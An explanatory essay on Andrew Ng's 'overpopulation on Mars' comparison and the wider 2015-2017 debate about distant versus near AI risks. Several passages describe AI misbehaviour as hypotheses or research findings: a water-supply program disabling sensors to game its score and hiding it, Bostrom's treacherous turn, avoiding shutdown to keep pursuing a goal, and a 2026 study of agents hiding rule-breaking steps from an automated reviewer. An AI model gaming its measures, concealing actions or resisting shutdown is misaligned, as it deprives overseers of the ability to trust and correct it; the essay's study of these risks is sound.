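# Andrew Ng's "overpopulation on Mars" comparison and the case for attending to nearer AI problems

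## What did Andrew Ng say, and what was he answering?

Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist who helped bring machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, out of university laboratories and into commercial products. In 2015, while he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewers asked him whether AI might one day threaten humanity. He replied that he worked on that danger no more than he worked on overpopulation on Mars. People have repeated the comparison so often that it now stands for the view that nearer problems, such as lost jobs and biased systems, deserve more attention today than the long-term risk that a far more capable AI will escape human control and do catastrophic harm.

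Ng was already one of the best-known people in his field when he made the remark. He began teaching at Stanford University in 2002 and later directed its AI laboratory. In 2011 he helped to start Google Brain, a research project inside Google whose software learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, credits that project with setting off mainstream interest in deep learning, or machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Ng also co-founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. He joined Baidu in May 2014 and announced his resignation in March 2017. The dated versions of the Mars remark below all come from that period.

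### Narrow systems, human-level AI and superintelligence

The AI that companies were selling in 2015 was narrow. Each system could do one task or a few, such as recognising speech or ranking advertisements, and was useless for anything else.

Most of these systems were built with supervised learning, in which engineers collect many inputs and label each one with the right answer. In his interview with Harris, Ng called the input X and the answer Y. If X is an email, Y might be "spam" or "not spam"; if X is an audio clip, Y is a transcript. The program predicts Y from X, compares its prediction with the label, and adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network to make the next prediction a little more accurate. After enough rounds, it can produce a good Y for an X it wasn't trained on. Ng told Harris that almost all the economic value of AI at the time came from this technique. In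 unsupervised learning, the program finds structure in data without labels. The cat network at Google Brain had learned this way, but Ng still described unsupervised learning algorithms as "incredibly rudimentary" compared with what a human brain can do.

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to do the range of intellectual tasks that a person can. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Neither existed in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark defines both terms in much the same way in his book *Life 3.0*, and sive.rs lists his definitions in its notes on the book. He defines consciousness separately, as "subjective experience", so by his definitions a machine could be superintelligent whether or not it felt anything. This distinction helps in reading Ng, who sometimes answered questions about dangerous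 AI by talking about sentience.

### The warnings of 2014 and early 2015

Worry about superintelligence had institutional backing before it reached a large public. According to a timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with the dangers of AI as its main topic. The worry reached a larger public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Public debate about human self-destruction had centred on nuclear war and ecological collapse, and an essay in New Left Review dates the addition of AI to that book.

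Bostrom worried that people might build a system much more capable than themselves, give it a goal that did not quite match what they wanted, and then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Such a system could cause harm without hating anyone. Tegmark later illustrated this with an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill in the valley.

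Several famous people then voiced concern about AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". The physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI beyond the human level could bring enormous benefits but could also end the human race if people deployed it carelessly. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more measured. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a guide for university teachers, quotes him as saying "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". But he thought machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and would not be strong enough to worry about until a few decades later.

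None of these three was an AI researcher, as journalists noted, but some people in the field were also concerned. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued against fully autonomous AI systems at a 2015 workshop of the American defence research agency DARPA.

The two groups met in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of January 2015. The meeting was hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tegmark had co-founded to reduce risks to humanity's survival, with Musk and Hawking on its scientific advisory board. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* traces the meeting to Tegmark's New Year's resolution on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about things he wasn't trying to fix, though the planning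 must have started earlier, since the guests were in Puerto Rico within days. On 12 January the institute published an open letter that had circulated among the participants. More than 150 people signed at the outset, including Hawking, Musk, DeepMind's founders and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley.

The letter was short and mild. Its signatories said that AI could do great good, perhaps even eradicate disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to obtain the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. Tegmark wanted wording that would be acceptable both to people who regarded superintelligence as a serious threat to human survival and to people such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage of the risks was harming the field's reputation. Much of the twelve-page research agenda that accompanied the letter concerned near-term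 issues, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the effect of automation on jobs. The agenda closed with a concern raised by Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, that people could one day lose control of superintelligent systems. According to a review of Tegmark's book in Communications of the ACM, Tegmark secured a $10 million donation from Musk for the institute.

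### How the remark changed between 2015 and 2017

Ng was already criticising talk of killer robots before he made the Mars comparison. At the RE.WORK Deep Learning Summit in January 2015, the month of the open letter, he told the audience that talk of "evil killer robots" was an unfortunate distraction from technology's effect on labour. 33rd Square's *Andrew Ng on Deep Learning and Technological Unemployment* (2015) doesn't mention Mars in its account of the talk, but the account is short and could easily have left the comparison out.

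Ng made the Mars comparison about a month later, in an interview with the news site Fusion. The article is now undated on a successor site, as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, but Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it on 27 February 2015, so Ng must have given the interview by then. The reporter presented him as a practitioner answering Musk and Hawking, whom the article describes as lacking close knowledge of current technology. The article does not mention Bostrom or Gates.

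This is the fullest of the early versions. Ng said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He imagined that, with luck, people would have colonised Mars hundreds of years from now. The colony might become crowded and polluted, people there might be dying, and somebody might demand to know how he could not care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know which.

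Ng gave a second interview within about ten weeks, speaking over Skype to Caleb Garling for WIRED. The science blog Ciencia en Canoa reposted the conversation on 6 May as *Andrew Ng* (2015). Garling asked for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng said a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now if people invented a technology that nobody had yet heard of, but added that he could not say what would happen even in the next five years. He repeated the Mars comparison without the earlier details of pollution and dying colonists, saying only that people have never set foot on the planet and so can hardly worry productively about overpopulation there.

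In 2016 HuffPost republished Ng's answer to a question on Quora, the question-and-answer site, about whether AI is an existential threat to humanity. *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity* opens with the comparison and a one-line justification: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" This version is the most likely to be his considered wording, because he wrote it himself. The others passed through a reporter, and both 2015 interviews in which he mentioned Mars are write-ups of conversations.

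Ng also made the comparison on stage. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported his talk at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. He granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about them killing anyone. He did not object to a committee studying the question, "but I don't want to be on it". A year later, Lynch (2017) reported on a talk Ng gave to Stanford's business school, in which he softened the comparison to "a little bit like" worrying about a crowded Mars.

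| Date | Occasion | Object of worry, in Ng's words | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2015 | Fusion interview, copy at Splinter | "AI from turning evil" | Hundreds of years, maybe thousands |
| By 6 May 2015 | WIRED interview, copy at Ciencia en Canoa | "AI turning evil" | Hundreds of years, given a technology not yet invented |
| 2016 | Quora answer by Ng, republished by HuffPost | "AI evil superintelligence" | No figure |
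| 9 March 2016 | Structure Data talk, reported by Higginbotham | "killer robots" | No figure; possible "some day" |
| 11 March 2017 (publication) | Stanford business school talk, reported by Lynch | "evil AI killer robots" | Hundreds or thousands of years, for AI to become sentient |

Every version of the comparison mentions Mars, but Ng's description of the AI fear varies. "AI turning evil" describes a change in a machine's character, while "killer robots" suggests bodies and violence. "Evil superintelligence" is closest to the subject of Bostrom's book, although Bostrom's machine need not be evil. Ng also mixed the phrases. In the Quora answer alone he went from "AI evil superintelligence" to "AI threatening humanity" to "evil killer AI", and in September 2015 he combined two of them when he spoke to Harris of "AI evil killer robots and super-intelligence hype". The word "evil" appears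 in four of the five versions in the table. In the two cases where the questioner's wording is on record, the word was Ng's own addition. Garling had said "destructive", and the Quora question used the phrase "existential threat".

The dates also change. In both 2015 interviews, the danger is centuries away. The two 2016 versions give no number. In 2017, Lynch gives a figure of hundreds or thousands of years, but for the arrival of sentience rather than the danger.

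### The sentence that people quote

The most widely circulated wording is "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." It matches none of the direct quotations in the table. The closest is the line from Structure Data, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", which opens with a different verb and includes the word "today". Ng also used "today" in the Quora answer and at Stanford.

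That makes a paraphrase more likely than a quotation, and the sentence does read like a headline. But it could still be his. Ng gave a keynote on deep learning at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2015, a few weeks after the Fusion interview. According to the abstract printed by insideHPC (2015), the talk would separate hype from reality on a subject that people had linked to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". He may well have said something close to the popular sentence there or at another talk. Because its origin is unconfirmed, a careful writer would credit Ng with the comparison but quote one of the dated versions.

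Tegmark did more than most to establish the popular wording of Ng's remark. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he sorted opinion about advanced AI into camps and introduced one of them with the sentence, in quotation marks and attributed to Ng. In the passage, as reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he calls this "the techno-skeptic position, eloquently articulated by Andrew Ng". Tegmark himself disagreed with the remark, and he had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, which was partly about the concern it made light of. The book was widely read. 80,000 Hours calls it a best-seller, and Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia* mentions favourable reviews in *Science*, *Nature* and quite a few newspapers. Quotewise files the sentence under Tegmark, so some readers now encounter Ng's comparison as a Tegmark quotation.

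Other variants circulated in the same year. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes Ng as saying that worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Its version ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", which appears in none of the five versions above.

### Killer robots in films and on the battlefield

Blumenthal and colleagues also placed the remark in an odd context. Right after describing an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, they cited Ng as an observer who was less concerned, although he and the signatories were talking about different kinds of machines.

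The "killer robot" in Ng's remarks is the kind in films such as *The Terminator*, a machine intelligent enough to turn on people of its own accord. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, which doesn't require general intelligence or a will of its own. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* treats such weapons separately from superintelligence. His example is a small drone that would cost little more than a smartphone once mass-produced. Given a person's photograph and address, it would carry out a series of narrow tasks to find the person, kill them and destroy itself.

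Diplomats were already discussing these weapons in 2015, the year Ng first made his Mars remark. UBC Magazine's *Yesterday’s Tomorrow* reports that ORi, an international group that surveys public opinion on robots, presented its findings on the weapons at the United Nations that November. The research agenda from Puerto Rico had listed them among the near-term concerns in January.

A person can also fear autonomous weapons while doubting the film's scenario. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, was a spokesman for a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In Stanford CIS's *How Scared Should I Be of the Singularity?* he remarks that computer systems "are not good at coming up with their own goals", and the reporter who interviewed him adds that their successes at chess and face recognition came from huge amounts of data supplied by humans. Ng says nothing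 about autonomous weapons in the five versions of the Mars remark.

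## Did Ng think the risk was distant or unreal?

Ng may have meant that AI will be dangerous in some later century, since people may one day settle Mars and a settlement there could become crowded. Or he may have meant that the danger is imaginary, since overpopulation on Mars is a ridiculous thing to worry about. Between 2015 and 2017 he said things that support both readings, sometimes in the same interview.

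He also gave several reasons for not worrying, and they imply different things about the future. He gave one some weeks before the Fusion interview, in an email sent after the RE.WORK summit in January and published in Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*. Ng called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown, because software that was becoming more intelligent was not necessarily about to become sentient. The table compares that email with the Fusion interview and the Quora answer.

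| Claim | Ng's words | Source | What it implies about a future danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is very far off | "maybe there will be some AI that turn evil" | Fusion interview, copy at Splinter | Grants that there may be one |
| Today's methods don't lead to it | "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil" | Fusion interview, copy at Splinter | Rules it out for current software only |
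| There is no productive way to work on it now | "I don't know how to productively work on that" | Fusion interview, copy at Splinter | Leaves the question open |
| Intelligence is not sentience | "There's a big difference between intelligence and sentience" | Email to Garling | Rules it out only if a dangerous AI must be sentient |
| The fear has no real object | "misallocate resources to address a phantom" | Quora answer by Ng | Denies it, if he meant the word literally |

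### Hundreds of years, or perhaps decades

Ng conceded most when he talked about timing. In the Fusion interview he said that overpopulation on Mars "might be a serious problem and we'll have to deal with it" once people lived there. By that analogy, dangerous AI may also become a serious problem, and in both 2015 interviews he allowed that it might, some centuries from now. A blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), quotes him as saying in 2015, "There could be a race of killer robots in the far future". The quotation is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the interviews, but it is consistent with them.

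Ng discussed the subject at greatest length in his Stanford talk of early 2017. According to the full transcript, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he said that the breakthrough needed for sentience might come in decades, hundreds of years or thousands of years, and added "I really don't know". Lynch's summary left out the possibility of decades. Ng was listing possibilities rather than making a forecast, so his mention of decades is weak evidence of what he expected. Still, the omission is a large one, because most of the business students in the audience could have expected to live another few decades. Ng also said that part of him hoped for the breakthrough.

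He was similarly imprecise when he spoke to TIME while still at Baidu, complaining of people who talked about "things that could be hundreds of years away". He never explained how he arrived at that figure, and "could be" allows for a much shorter one.

### Why supervised learning gave no path

Ng's argument about methods was better than his argument about dates. He told Fusion that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he and his colleagues were building to software that turns evil. He based this on the limits of supervised learning, in which a system learns to map inputs to outputs. In September 2015, he told Harris that this was "such a narrow form of learning" and that its narrowness was one reason the hype about superintelligence was overblown. People learn in many other ways, and he thought researchers hadn't yet found the right ideas for imitating those ways.

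At Stanford, Ng went into more detail because several people had sent in questions about killer robots and he thought it would help them to know what a neural network is. His example was a program that predicts the price of a house. The simplest version fits a straight line through past sales to predict price from size. A larger network strings many such simple functions together. From the number of bedrooms, the postcode and the wealth of the neighbourhood, it might first estimate how large a family the house would suit and how good the local schools are, then use those estimates to predict the price. Engineers don't have to specify these intermediate quantities, because the network learns useful ones when given enough examples, but its output is still a price. Ng said the analogy with the brain had encouraged people to imagine that engineers were building artificial brains, when researchers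 had almost no idea how the brain works.

Supervised learning also needs a lot of labelled data. Baidu had trained its speech recogniser on about 50,000 hours of transcribed audio, and Ng expected to use 100,000 hours in 2017, which would take more than ten years to play. The company's face recognition system had learned from 200 million images. Much of this data comes from people, who transcribe audio or diagnose X-rays. Ng had noticed that AI tended to improve quickly on a task until it did about as well as a person, and then improve more slowly. Past that point, people could no longer give it better answers to copy or explain where it was going wrong.

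Ng concluded from this pattern that AI would compete with workers at exactly the things people can do. The pattern also bears on superintelligence, though he didn't make that connection in the talk. A method that learns from human answers has no obvious way of going far beyond human ability in nearly every field. He allowed exceptions where a machine can take in more data than any person, such as Amazon, which he said recommended books to him better than his wife did.

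Ng made a related argument about translation in the Fusion interview. Programs had by then processed more paired English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that people must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". The reporter had asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, and remarked in the article that Ng hadn't answered.

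That is a fair complaint, and it applies to the whole technical argument. The argument is good evidence that the systems of 2015 were not about to become superintelligent, but it doesn't show how long researchers will need to find better methods. Ng knew they were looking, and his own group was among those working on unsupervised learning, which can use far more data because nobody has to label it. In March 2016 Higginbotham, reporting on the Structure Data talk, also mentioned other kinds of learning, including those behind the Google program that had won at Go the night before.

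### The "phantom" in the Quora answer

The strongest evidence that Ng thought the danger unreal is his Quora answer, where he wrote that he didn't see "any realistic path to AI threatening humanity". He had told Fusion nearly the same thing, but with a qualification about the software people were working on at the time. Without that qualification, the Quora sentence sounds as if he ruled out the danger for good when it is quoted alone.

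In context, Ng most likely meant only that he saw no path from current methods. He had just explained that AI was "still very limited" because nearly all its value came from supervised learning, which depends on labelled data. In the next paragraph he described other kinds of learning and wrote that everyone hoped for a breakthrough, "but none of us can predict when there will be one". If he meant that there was no path at all, he was ruling out the consequences of a breakthrough that hadn't happened yet, and it is hard to see how he could have known what they would be.

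Ng also wrote that fears of "evil killer AI" were already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom. The quotation marks around "evil killer AI" are his own, which suggests that he was dismissing the villain of the films and not every way an advanced system might do harm. He had also begun the answer by speaking of worry "today", so he may have meant only that no such danger existed in 2016. The answer doesn't make clear how much he meant to dismiss, and a policymaker deciding whether to pay for research would want to know.

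### Could a system without feelings be dangerous?

Ng brought up sentience, the ability to feel or experience something, several times. He told Fusion that most of the people he talked to didn't think they were on the path to it, and at Stanford the first reason he gave for disliking the hype was that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient." The lack of a path to sentience is reassuring only if an AI has to be sentient before it can be a threat.

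An AI probably doesn't need to be conscious to cause harm. Suppose a city puts a program in charge of its water supply and scores it on how few contamination alarms go off. The city wants clean water, but the easiest way to get a good score is to disconnect the sensors. If the program finds that solution and has the access to carry it out, people will drink unsafe water, even though the program has no feelings about them and no wish to hurt them. A simple program would probably never find this solution, and if it did, the engineers would notice and reconnect the sensors. A far more capable one might predict that this would lower its score, and so hide what it had done. The harm depends on what the program can do and what goal it has, and would be the same if the program were conscious.

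The example shows that a system doesn't need to be sentient to do serious harm. It doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, because a sensible city would choose a better measure, test the program first and restrict what it could control. Ng could have argued that engineers will always be able to take such precautions, but he didn't in these statements. He therefore left open what would happen in the case that worried Bostrom, where a system much more capable than people felt nothing and had a badly specified goal.

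Ng may also have been using "sentience" loosely. When the Fusion reporter asked him about sentient AI, he talked about human-level AI, as though they were the same. If he meant only human-like general ability, his remarks about sentience add nothing to his claim that supervised learning doesn't lead to such ability.

People who took the long-term risk seriously noticed the problem straight away. In March 2015, members of LessWrong, a forum with many such readers, discussed the Fusion interview in a thread called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"). One objected that AIs don't turn evil. Another suggested that the trouble would come from a gap between what programmers write and what they value. A third was unimpressed, and said that all technologies raise safety issues and that fire burnt some people without being the most pressing threat to humanity's existence.

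The most useful comment in the thread separated three questions: whether dangerous AI is coming soon, whether it will look like the machines in films ("the Hollywood question"), and whether a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The last idea, called orthogonality, implies that becoming more intelligent won't by itself make a system's goals good. Ng clearly answered no to the first two questions. The commenter hadn't read enough of him to know his view on the third, and it is hard to find one in what he said up to 2017. He never claimed that a very intelligent machine would want what people want. But he spoke of AI "turning" evil, which made it sound as if a machine would be harmless until something changed its character. A machine with a badly specified goal would have the wrong goal from the start.

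The same commenter added that none of this addressed Ng's shortest objection, that he couldn't see a productive problem to work on. Another commenter, even after looking into the issue, thought Ng was right about this in the ordinary sense of "productive".

### The NIPS symposium of December 2015

At the end of that year, Ng had to defend his position against people who disagreed with him at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), a machine-learning meeting that drew almost 4,000 people to Montreal. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *NIPS 2015* reproduces the programme for *Algorithms Among Us*, a symposium there on the effects of machine learning on society, which lists Ng on two panels. The first asked whether human-level AI would ever arrive and, if so, when. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, moderated it. The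 second, which also included Bostrom, asked what research would be worth starting now if human-level AI was going to arrive. Shortly before the second panel, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang raised the problem of badly specified goals in a talk on how hard it is to write a specification for AI.

Both published accounts of what Ng said come from the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico meeting and wanted more research on AI safety. In *NIPS Symposium 2015*, Conn (2015) announced that the institute was a co-sponsor. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) wrote that she had helped to organise the event. Both writers so had a reason to emphasise any sign that a famous sceptic was softening his position.

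According to Krakovna, Ng changed his comparison from Mars to "overpopulation on Alpha Centauri", the nearest star system to the Sun. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, remembered the point as being about the difficulties of travelling there. In either version, Ng made the problem sound more remote than he had in February, when he hoped for a colony on Mars.

As Krakovna reports it, his main argument was that even superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, can't predict anything five years ahead, so predictions over longer periods are useless. Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about what will happen after five years can't rule out human-level AI in twenty.

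Shanahan was right, and his reply seriously weakens Ng's position. If long-range forecasts are useless, so is the forecast that AI won't be dangerous for hundreds of years. Ng had already had this problem in the WIRED interview reposted by Ciencia en Canoa, where he spoke of centuries while admitting that he couldn't see five years ahead. A LessWrong commenter had made a similar point in March about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the long-term risk. The commenter said the institute's position was that nobody should be confident of having all the time they need, not that dangerous AI would come soon. To keep his conclusion, Ng would have to give up the dates and rely on his technical argument about supervised learning, which doesn't show when a better method will turn up.

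He also made a long-range prediction at the symposium, where Conn reports that he spoke of the likelihood of another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls, perhaps for decades, because researchers have hit a wall. By the Stanford talk a little over a year later, he had changed his mind. He said AI had been through perhaps two winters and had now reached an "eternal spring", since supervised learning alone was enough to transform several industries. That claim is about commercial value and doesn't imply that superintelligence is any closer, but giving up the prediction of another winter removed one of his reasons for thinking it remote.

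Ng was just as wary of forecasts of rapid progress. On a 2017 panel transcribed in Sinovation Ventures' *The Future of AI*, he called exponential thinking "an easy sound bite" and said he didn't know whether progress in AI was exponential. This is a reasonable objection to predicting the date of human-level AI by extending a curve, but it doesn't support a date centuries away.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, partly disagreed with Ng and called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He accepted that the risks weren't imminent in the way the media usually suggested, but thought that a change as large as advanced AI called for technical, social and legal preparation. He argued that it was better to be ready early than to start preparing once people needed the answers.

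Legg also proposed research topics, which Krakovna lists. They included the stability of a system's goals (whether it keeps its original goals as it changes) and interruptibility (whether people can reliably stop it). He also suggested work on containment, so that researchers could run a system without letting it affect the outside world, and on making thought experiments like those in Bostrom's book precise. These proposals were a direct response to Ng's complaint that he didn't know how to work on the problem. They don't prove that anyone could have made progress on these topics in 2015, but they gave Ng something specific to dispute, and neither Krakovna nor Conn records that he did.

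### Research that Ng was happy to leave to others

In both accounts of the symposium, Ng approved of other people working on AI safety. Krakovna writes that he "endorsed long-term AI safety research", and that it wasn't his cup of tea but he thought someone should be doing it. Conn quotes him as saying, "I'm actually glad there are other parts of society studying ethical parts of AI". The "ethical parts of AI" could include bias or privacy as easily as superintelligence, so the quotation supports a milder endorsement than the one Krakovna describes.

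His statements elsewhere support the milder version. His remark at Structure Data about committees he wouldn't want to join came only three months after the symposium. At Stanford he gave limited support to research on "anti evil AI." He called it a positive thing, but said that he usually wanted to say yes to research on almost any subject, and that he would be content with two people, or maybe ten, working on this one in the United States. He added that ten people working on overpopulation on Mars would be fine too.

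Ng objected to how much was being spent on the risk. He told the Stanford audience that there was "a massive misallocation of resources", and he blamed a cycle in which frightening claims attract money from wealthy people and governments, and the funded work then produces more frightening claims. He said a small group had a financial incentive to continue the cycle, but he didn't name anyone or give any figures. Conn had listed some of the money a year earlier. Besides Musk's $10 million, it included $15 million for the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a promise of $1 billion to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Krakovna noted that OpenAI planned to spend its first few years on deep learning, so it would be misleading to count the whole $1 billion as money for preventing evil AI. Without that sum, the total is small compared with what companies were spending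 on AI, though it would certainly have paid for more than ten people.

### A distant risk and an unreal fear

On balance, Ng thought in those years that the risk was distant. In comments to Fusion and WIRED and at Structure Data, he acknowledged that AI could become dangerous in the future, and his apparent denial in the Quora answer is best read as a statement about the AI of the time. He considered the fear itself unreal because he thought it had no basis in any technology that he or his colleagues knew how to build. He was entitled to be confident about that, since he knew the technology as well as anyone.

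Ng had much less reason to be confident that the danger was centuries away. He gave no argument for that timescale, his views on forecasting counted against it, and by 2017 he was willing to mention decades. He kept describing the danger as a machine that becomes sentient or turns evil, so he never said whether a very capable machine that did neither would worry him.

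## Does the comparison with Mars hold as an argument?

Even if dangerous AI was centuries away in 2015, it doesn't follow that people should have left the problem alone. Several steps lie between those two claims. Ng never set them out, and his comparison makes them easy to overlook, because every one of them is plausible for Mars. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Dangerous AI is a long way off.
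2. People will get plenty of warning before it arrives.
3. Most of the work they do before that warning will be wasted.
4. The same effort would do more good on something else.
5. So nobody, or hardly anybody, should work on it now.

The conclusion that nobody should work on the problem is stronger than what Ng first said. In the Fusion interview, he explained why he himself didn't work on it. That choice needs little defence, since someone who is unusually good at building speech recognisers may do best to go on building them, even if the world is short of safety researchers. The stronger conclusion applies to everyone, including mathematicians and philosophers who were never going to build a speech recogniser. Ng came close to it in his later Stanford talk, when he said that ten people in the whole United States would be enough.

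### How much does distance settle?

Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answered Ng by name. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. The same example appears in the slides for his earlier talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), with the collision in 2066.

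Russell's asteroid example shows that a danger fifty years away can be urgent. It doesn't show that AI is such a danger, because the asteroid has a known orbit and a known date of impact. Ng complained that he could see no path from current software to a dangerous machine, so he would have said that nobody had identified a comparable threat from AI.

Russell's slides also contain a warning about experts who see no path. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one case, though, and Russell picked it. Experts have also been too optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist recalled that people in the 1960s thought a program that could play chess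 would be able to do anything.

Both mistakes are reasons to put wide margins of error on any predicted date, as Shanahan had told Ng at NIPS. A danger that most people expect in a later century then still has some chance of arriving in this one. How much that chance matters depends on the other premises.

### Would people see it coming?

Overpopulation is easy to see coming. The people running a colony on Mars would know how many residents it had and how much air, water and living space each had. The figures would get worse over years or decades, and at any point the colonists could bring in fewer people or build more housing. A late response would be uncomfortable but could still work.

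Hanson thinks AI will be similar in the respects that matter. He told AI Impacts that he expects people to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, because progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning it rarely comes in a few large jumps. In academic research, the most-cited papers account for only a small part of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total improvement. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, Google's Go program, was something of a jump, but thought it no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. If AI improves like this, weak systems will fail first and in small ways, and engineers can learn from the failures.

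Other people expect much less warning. In the scenario that Hanson has debated for years with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one system begins to improve itself and becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can react. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but he agrees that if AI does arrive this way, people can only prepare beforehand. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, also treats the speed of that change as a central point of disagreement.

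A slower system could also surprise people if it hid its intentions. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". Suppose a system has a badly specified goal and understands that its operators can switch it off. While they can, its best plan is to behave well, so its record will look excellent until nobody can stop it. The system doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown. Russell wrote in his slides that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and almost any other goal is also harder to achieve after a shutdown.

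Hanson's examples of citations and locomotives are decent evidence that progress will be gradual. They have less bearing on concealment, because a locomotive can't detect an inspection and change how it runs.

When Ng made his remark, neither side had evidence from real systems. There is now a little, and some of it favours Hanson. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on safety research, monitored 1,601 of their runs and caught cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents had hidden a rule-breaking step, such as using data from the test, so that an automated reviewer would approve their method. These agents were far from superintelligent, so people are getting early signs of trouble. But the figure covers only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and it would have been lower if the agents had been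 better at hiding it.

### Moving to Mars with nothing to breathe

Russell also compared AI development to a different Mars scenario, in which everyone is sent there "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat". He pointed out that people were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable, with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. The 2017 slides have a shorter version, in which billions are already being spent on the move and there is "no plan for what to breathe".

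His version changes when the harm occurs. Overpopulation would come long after the first landing, when there would be a colony full of people to deal with it. A lack of air would kill the first arrivals within minutes, so somebody has to solve that problem before the ship leaves. Ng's patience is sensible if losing control of AI is like running out of living space, but waiting is a terrible plan if it is like running out of air.

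Russell's comparison does not establish which of these is right. It assumes that the ship is already being built, meaning that current AI research leads to superintelligence. Ng denied this, and it is not obvious that spending billions on better speech recognition brings superintelligence closer. The comparison also assumes that the ship has no air, meaning that a superintelligence built with current methods would be unsafe. Russell argues this because engineers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, and nobody can write down everything people care about. That is a serious argument, but a sceptic can reply that engineers will find better ways to convey what they want as machines improve. Finally, in 2015 nobody could list what a safe superintelligence would need, whereas everyone knows that people need oxygen and roughly how much.

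Russell had some ideas about what might go on such a list. One was that a machine should be unsure what its owner wants and should treat the owner's behaviour as evidence, which would give it a reason to let itself be switched off.

In an invented example, a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. Going ahead regardless would gain the owner 2 points on average, and switching itself off would gain nothing. If the robot leaves the decision to the owner, who will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, the average gain is 6 points. A robot whose goal is to benefit its owner will therefore leave its off switch working.

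The result depends on an owner who can recognise a bad plan and a robot that is unsure whether it knows best, since a robot that is certain of this gains nothing by asking. Even so, the reasoning doesn't depend on how anyone builds the robot, so people could work on it before they knew what a superintelligence would look like.

### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is that early work may fit the wrong kind of system. Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They would not have known what a reactor, a website or a police force was. Founding a field of study would not have helped them, because in his view people should build up a field only shortly before they need it. Sceptics arguing online in 2015 made a similar point, that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer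 hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards where German spies couldn't read them.

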